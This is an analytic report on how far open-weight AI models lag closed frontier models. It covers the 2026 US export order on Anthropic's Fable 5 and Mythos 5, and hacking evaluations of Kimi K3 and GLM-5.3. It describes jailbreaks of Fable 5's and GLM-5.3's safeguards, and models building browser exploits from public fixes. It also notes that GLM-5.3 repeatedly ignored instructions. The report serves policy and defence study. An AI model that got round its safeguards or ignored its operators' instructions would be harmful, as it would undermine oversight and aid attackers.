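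Some errors make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often rent an open model from another company instead of using the developer's own service. If that company has set the model up badly, the model's scores fall. Prompts also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The British institute did not look for the best settings for open models, and says that it probably underestimated them slightly.

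Limits on a test can have a larger effect. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) had 26 models read a report on an attack and write a rule to detect it. The standard test allows 70 messages per task and gives no marks to a model that runs out, even for stages it has completed. One small DeepSeek model ran out on 12 of 50 tasks. When the researchers raised the limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The best open models matched the best closed models in the trial with or without the limit, but the trial covered only one defensive job and did not include Anthropic's strongest models.

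Estimates can also miss the most capable closed models because developers don't release everything they have. Epoch AI can include a model only if enough public test results exist for it. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. CAISI, which had access, found that it achieved 57 per cent of the goals in a test of building working attacks, while GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent. An estimate based on public products would leave such a model out. That may be reasonable for someone comparing products, but a government that wants to know what its own country's laboratories can do needs an estimate that includes these models, which gives a longer lag.

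A month of lag also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while models that do not reason at length have gained only six. A four-month lag amounts to two points at the slower rate and almost five at the faster one. Open models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

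In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to using one set of tests to compare open and closed models over their whole history, because each test suits the models of its own time. A 2023 test is too easy for 2026 models, and nearly all 2023 models fail a difficult modern test, so it cannot rank them. Long trends are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models released around the same time.

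### DeepSeek R1

By some measures, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, but had not explained in detail how it trained the model. DeepSeek started with V3, a strong non-reasoning model it had published that December, and trained it further on problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to reason at length. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the method on 20 January.

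On several of the 17 tests in the comparison described above, the preview of o1 was the first model to reach certain scores, and R1 was the first open model to reach them, 4.3 months later. The gap was smallest around then and has grown since. A likely reason is that the first steps in training a model to reason were cheap and easy to copy, and closed developers then spent far more on the same technique.

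On the Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb, open models' lag behind closed ones was longest when DeepSeek published V3, a month before R1, and shortest in April 2026. The index consists of difficult recent tests that favour models that reason, so V3 did no better on it than Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. When the lag was shortest depends on the tests used, and R1 is not a good starting point for a general trend.

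R1's practical importance is also in dispute. An Epoch AI newsletter presented it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the price. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the programming jobs that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but in Epoch AI's table even an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2, a little below o1, which had been on sale since December 2024.

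### How open developers catch up

Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have far fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold in the Biden administration's export rule. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with about a seventh of the computation.

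Better methods explain part of the saving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed to run a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If the computing needed for training fell at the same rate, it would drop by a little more than half in eight months. Even after that adjustment, DeepSeek would have used about a third of the expected amount. Good engineering, distillation or errors in the estimates could account for the rest.

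To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it very many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid to find out what good answers look like. In 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, as The Decoder reported. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking, and The Decoder argued that this result fit the accusation.

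The test results are weak evidence that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's models. Anthropic screens requests for help with hacking, so anyone copying its models would collect few good examples of that skill, which could leave the copy weak at hacking. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had given Kimi K3 less practice at hacking or had less computing power.

Distillation cannot remove the lag entirely, because developers cannot copy a model's answers until they have access to it. A closed company can delay copying by limiting who may use a new model or by banning accounts that send suspiciously many questions. Closed companies therefore have a commercial reason to hold back their best models, besides any concern about safety.

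Open developers also learn from published research, including each other's. Any company could read how DeepSeek had made R1 and apply the method to its own model. Such further training can produce results quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after its predecessor. The two share a base model, and Z.ai credited the whole improvement to training after the main run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A developer with a good base model does not have to repeat the most expensive stage each time a competitor moves ahead.

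### The lag before a model runs at home

Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models have to rent hardware. A company that rents it out could in principle refuse suspicious customers, but no one can do this when people run a model on their own computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

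Cost also affects who can get the best performance from a model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while the price of running the newest frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold. On a test of graduate-level science in November 2025, open models gave the best results at low and moderate budgets, and closed models had the highest scores overall. A small business or a petty criminal may therefore care less about the lag than a company or government that needs the best model at any price.

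### Will the gap close?

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who founded a company that runs AI models, did not take the date seriously. He repeated the calculation for 18 tests and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's best figure for an open model's lag was 93 days.

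By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can handle is also growing faster for open models, doubling every 3.9 months compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But small errors in either rate would change that date a great deal, and each new release can shift the gap by several points. Mozilla put the gap at five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September 2026, while Epoch AI's average for the first five months of the year was eight.

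Published methods and distillation help open developers follow closely behind closed ones, but neither supplies the computing power to train a model better than any available to copy. A shortage of chips might widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of text the world's AI hardware can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for it grows about tenfold. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. But an American company with plenty of chips could close the gap at any time by publishing a frontier model.

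### Time for defenders

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. A software company can use a new closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before criminals have an open model that is as good at finding them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to CyberScoop. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap. The British institute's tests a month later showed that the gap had narrowed but not closed.

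In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in AI models' hacking ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. Barry's estimate in October points to the later part of that range. But AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat these particular jumps.

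Defenders cannot spend the whole lag installing fixes, because the fixes have to be developed first. Suppose an open model takes five months to catch up, a software company needs two months to find and fix a flaw with a closed model, and a hospital takes four months to install the update. The hospital is then exposed for a month. Defenders also need access to the closed model, and if a company sells it to only a few customers, everyone else has to wait for the fixes.

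Publishing a fix can help attackers. Firefox's developers post changes to its code in public before users receive the updated browser. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have needed to click only once. The delay that matters here is the one between the public fix and the update. A longer lag between open and closed models would help only by keeping models like GLM-5.3 out of attackers' hands for longer.

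Low prices help attackers who can try many times. In the simulated network attack, a full run cost the British institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Defenders benefit from low prices too. In Garg and colleagues' test of writing detection rules, a small version of GLM-5.3 did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 for $2 instead of $50.

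A lag of a few months may be enough to fix important software, though not all of it. Amodei expects defences against a new virus to take years, so for biological dangers the same lag would give governments time to test a closed model and decide what to do about open ones, but not to develop and manufacture a vaccine.

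## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government used export law to cut people off from an AI model for the first time. It had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights. For 18 days the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so it could shut them off within hours and turn them on again later. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can take away from them.

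### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

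At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to the models without a licence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

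Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Checking would have been difficult even with more time, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that those companies might also have to find out which of their employees and contractors are foreign.

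On 23 June Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over losing access to Fable. Some of Legion's programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

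### The disputed flaw

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks claimed that the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic described something much milder in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that a tester had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known ones.

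When the order ended, Anthropic published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. If the results are right, foreign hackers could get the same help by downloading a free model, even with this technique blocked.

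Officials may have had another reason for the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* covers a report that they suspected a Chinese group of gaining access to Mythos. That would explain a ban on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since Americans can get around filters too. But the account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter with it, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

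Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, sees two theories of control behind the dispute. Anthropic argued from marginal risk, as supporters of open weights often do. The alternative is to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other available models have it too, because by the time anyone proves the ability is new, it may already have spread. This is a stronger argument for stopping the release of weights than for shutting off Fable 5, which Anthropic could have withdrawn later if the evidence had got worse.

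Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited both the safeguards and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases, so it is unclear which persuaded him.

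### A letter to one company

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but none had been used to bar all foreigners.

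Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This is an odd basis for an order that also excluded Canadian programmers. The second comes from a 2018 law and allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this second power before.

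On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the order in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the 2018 law requires, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

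The June order rested on a general trade law and bound one company, whereas nuclear controls rest on a dedicated statute, a treaty and inspection. Lutnick published no standard by which other developers could judge when their models might need a licence. Nuclear suppliers coordinate with one another, but the American government acted alone and cut off its allies. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos through Glasswing.

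The encryption rules are a closer match. They too covered foreigners inside the United States, and they gave officials the wide discretion that the judges in *Bernstein* objected to. Lutnick's order was just as open-ended, applying "until further notice". But the encryption rules were public and applied to every company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

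### Is using a model an export?

When somebody in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had long told companies that this kind of service was not an export. In 2009 it advised that giving a customer remote use of a computer does not ship or transmit any product, software or technology (Export Law Blog, *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*). In 2014 it said the same about letting customers use a program online without downloading it.

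Congress has also treated remote access as a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department control such access, and the bill was waiting in the Senate in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The department would probably not need the bill if it already had this power.

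Under the rules, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. The same essay compares this with object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation may be a far more practical way to copy a product, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that the rules allow some risk of copying.

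Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis for the order. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. That could justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

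The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, but a rule limited to them would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might have needed to fix the flaw. Under the existing rules, the government seems to have the weaker case. Legion raised the issue in its lawsuit, which was still pending when the order ended.

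Publishing weights avoids this dispute, because anyone who downloads them receives the technology itself. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable 5. The exemption fits a free download much better than a paid service. Officials could withdraw it for weights, as they did for encryption software in 1996, but they would face the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised.

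### What an order could do about a file

If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick could have made the company take down only its own copy on 12 June. Hackers who had already downloaded the weights would have had no reason to install the new filter.

In the 1990s Netscape, like Anthropic, could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners. Packt notes that once Netscape's browser was free to download, the company could not keep the version with strong encryption inside the United States. Anthropic could shut out every customer until the government was satisfied, but Netscape could not turn off the copies that foreigners already had.

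The episode is good evidence for people who want the most dangerous models to stay closed. The control worked quickly despite its doubtful legal basis, and it could be reversed. If Lutnick overreacted, his mistake deprived customers of a product for less than three weeks. But the shutdown could not recover answers people had already collected, so it would have come too late to stop anyone who had finished distilling the model.

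The ease of the shutdown is a problem for customers. A company that had built its products on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening because of a flaw it had nothing to do with. If it had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody could have cut off its access this way.

### Did customers move to open models?

William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, thinks strict controls send buyers to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he says this has happened with encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment. He thinks loose controls are also unsafe, because American technology would then reach China and Russia.

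The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after the order and advertised it with the claim that access to frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Its shares rose by over 30 per cent on the Monday, according to Gordon, though investors may have been responding to the new model as much as to Anthropic's troubles. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that businesses immediately used open-weight programming models from Moonshot, Z.ai and the Canadian company Cohere as a backup.

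The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for at least 30 per cent of American companies' use there every week from 8 February, and as much as 46 per cent by the middle of the year. In July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put the share at roughly 60 per cent, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier.

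Most of that growth came before the order. Chinese models were already the four most popular on OpenRouter the week Lutnick sent his letter, and price is an obvious reason. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, about 14 times as much. The July figures also cover American companies, so they are weak evidence about foreign ones, and customers who buy directly from Anthropic may be less willing to switch than OpenRouter's are. In August, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) linked the trend to Chinese models' growing ability.

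Foreign customers had other choices, too. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company with closed models, to strengthen its cyber defences. South Korea was already paying for Korean models, and one analyst expected Middle Eastern countries to try to build their own. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. That seems right, since Americans also lost access. But a European company would have lost the model whatever Lutnick intended.

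The order probably pushed some foreign customers from Anthropic towards open models, but none of the figures from 2026 show customers leaving for that reason. The effect may be too small to separate from that of the difference in price. Clear evidence would be a case like that of Brokat, the German company that won customers because American browsers could not offer them strong encryption.

A longer ban, or a series of short ones, could have a larger effect. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign companies could not avoid the risk of losing access by switching to another American developer, but a month later they could download Kimi K3.

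## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: near-frontier weights published in 2026

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It published the weights on 27 July. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find and exploit security flaws. People had argued for years about what would happen if someone published a model close to the frontier, and these releases began to provide evidence. By November, British officials were reporting more attacks by people using AI, some of them with cheap open models. Defenders were using open models too, and nobody could say how many of the attacks would have failed if the attackers hadn't had open models.

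### A model that needs a server

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot stores K3's weights at an average of about 4.5 bits each, so the file takes up only 1.56 terabytes. It also split the model into 896 sections, called experts, and K3 uses only 16 of them for each fragment of a word. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next fragment may need different experts.

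The whole file therefore has to fit into fast memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough room, but anyone using the older B200 chips needs at least sixteen of them. Hardly any individual owns such a server, and a company that wants to serve many customers needs several.

Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models at scale, which made K3 easier to host, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Most people use K3 through Moonshot or another hosting company, but a government or a well-funded gang could run the model on its own server.

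K3 was not especially cheap to use, either. Moonshot charged $15 per million word fragments of output, almost four times its price for Kimi K2.6. An average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, but only $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker or defender who wants to make thousands of attempts may do better with a smaller model.

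### Web pages and hard mathematics

K3 scored 57 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3 also became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The ranking is based on which results people prefer, and The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. On the scale such rankings normally use, a 48-point lead means people would pick K3's page over Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

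The same article reports a much worse result in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 per cent. K3 was also unreliable about facts. It answered 46 per cent of Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for K2.6, but it was more likely than K2.6 to make something up when it didn't know the answer.

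Moonshot ran its own tests with the model set to maximum effort, which uses far more computing than many customers would pay for. In his review *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, expected the model to do somewhat worse in practice than its scores suggested. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, complaining that people were judging K3 by tests that good models had nearly maxed out instead of giving it very hard problems. The mathematics result supports that complaint. An index that averages many tests can put two models close together even when one is far better at the hardest work.

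### The joint hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could test the model before the release only because Moonshot was already selling access to it. Neither could have made Moonshot delay the release if the results had been alarming.

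The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Models get credit for each stage they reach toward a working attack. The most severe outcome lets the attacker run any code on the target. The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the British institute had already used on GLM-5.2.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
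|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four commercially available closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access to the network and told it to attack.

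The institutes called these results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately left open. The samples were also small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

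The institutes compared K3 with American models whose filters they had switched off to find out the most those models could do, but the public gets the American models with the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal in July 2026 might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refused. The British institute had warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

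### Weeks or months behind?

Some commentators thought K3 had ended the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted him as saying that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* made much the same claim, arguing that K3 had caught up with models that were at the frontier only weeks earlier.

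Part of the disagreement is about whether to count K3's lag from the release of the model it matched or from the release of a better one. Artificial Analysis put K3 level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Anthropic released a better model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks after Fable 5's release and nearly three months after GPT-5.5's. Researchers who measure the lag use the longer figure. Nobody could download K3 until eleven days after the announcement, which lengthens the lag slightly.

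Nathan Lambert's estimate of three to five months is close to that. Mowshowitz put the gap at at least four months and most likely six. He relied partly on an unofficial early score on Epoch AI's index, which placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought K3 was about as good at long programming jobs as the best public models of January to March. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited in the review, judged that K3's main training run was about eight months behind and that later training had made up some of the difference.

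A lag of three to six months seems the most defensible estimate for general ability, with the lower end for everyday programming and office work. The description "caught up" fits web design, but it is hard to reconcile with the mathematics result or with a hacking test in which K3 never reached an outcome that the best American models reached about half the time.

K3 showed how little computing power a follower needs to stay close. Moonshot claims that K3's new design and training methods use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did. Lambert thinks Chinese companies have an easier job in one respect, because they are catching up and don't have to invent the next technique. He also thinks distillation contributed relatively little. Mowshowitz thinks it clearly contributed, though it is far from the whole explanation.

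Before the weights came out, Mowshowitz guessed that there was about a 10 per cent chance that people would regret the release and a 2 per cent chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. Lambert, who was less worried, wrote in Interconnects that even publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done relatively minor harm, though he expects that to change as models improve. Neither had much evidence about biological risks. Mowshowitz noted that nobody seemed to be publishing standard biology tests of open models, and passed on reports that K3 had no safeguards in that area. Moonshot said almost nothing about risk in its announcement.

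### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be good at hacking by letting it practise on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When the company announced the model on 14 August, it reported a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That score was higher than those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.ai compared.

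The company then held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. In an announcement that TraeAI reproduces in part, it said that such abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses earlier but also "create clear dual-use risks". OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their strongest hacking models more tightly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that both companies require organisations to register before using these models, and that this requirement has no end date.

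Two weeks is enough time to write some fixes, but not enough for most customers to install them. The delay also helped only with flaws the partners found in that time. Still, Z.ai had accepted that a developer should test for dangerous hacking skills before release, while it can still decide to withhold the weights. Moonshot had not delayed K3's weights for any such reason, and Z.ai had no known obligation to delay GLM-5.3's.

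The safeguards released with the weights were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their filters on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. As with GLM-5.2's refusals, the figures matter mainly for casual users.

Other testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking, though not the best overall. CAISI concluded this in September. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open model had done better in Irregular's tests, but the leading closed models had. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make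 it risky for both attackers and defenders to use.

Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April because it expected rivals to catch up. Both models can build complete attacks without help, but that does not make them equally good. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months, which puts it where they stood in January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

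### A thousand dollars per Firefox release

In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to attack all six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October, before users had received the fixes. Anyone who visited the attacker's web page could have lost files and saved passwords. The model had 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

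The cost of about $1,000 per version does not include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, partly on preliminary tests and on building a realistic copy of the setting with no internet connection. A criminal might spend less, having no reason to isolate the experiment, but the first success would still cost much more than the sixth and would require someone who knew how to set up the model. After that, attacking each new version of the browser costs little.

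The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying the same method against Chrome, but it failed. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better instructions or a better open model might succeed. They told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the recent attacks had depended on. Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October version, which should make similar attacks harder.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise they behaved just as an attacker would. Hosting companies could refuse suspicious customers, but these companies did not notice anything suspicious. This weakens the hope that hosting companies will prevent the misuse of models too large to run at home.

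The experiment's main lesson is for software companies. Firefox and Chrome send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. This is hardest for open-source projects, which develop their code in public. Keeping the code secret may not protect companies for long either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out the fixes in Windows from the finished program. Epoch AI had not tried that with an open model.

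### What Moonshot took out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Artificial Analysis had revised its index since July, so the score cannot be compared with K3's 57.

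This time Moonshot did consider hacking, and it says it removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material left in solved 90.5 per cent and the released version solved 81 per cent, so removing the material took away about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

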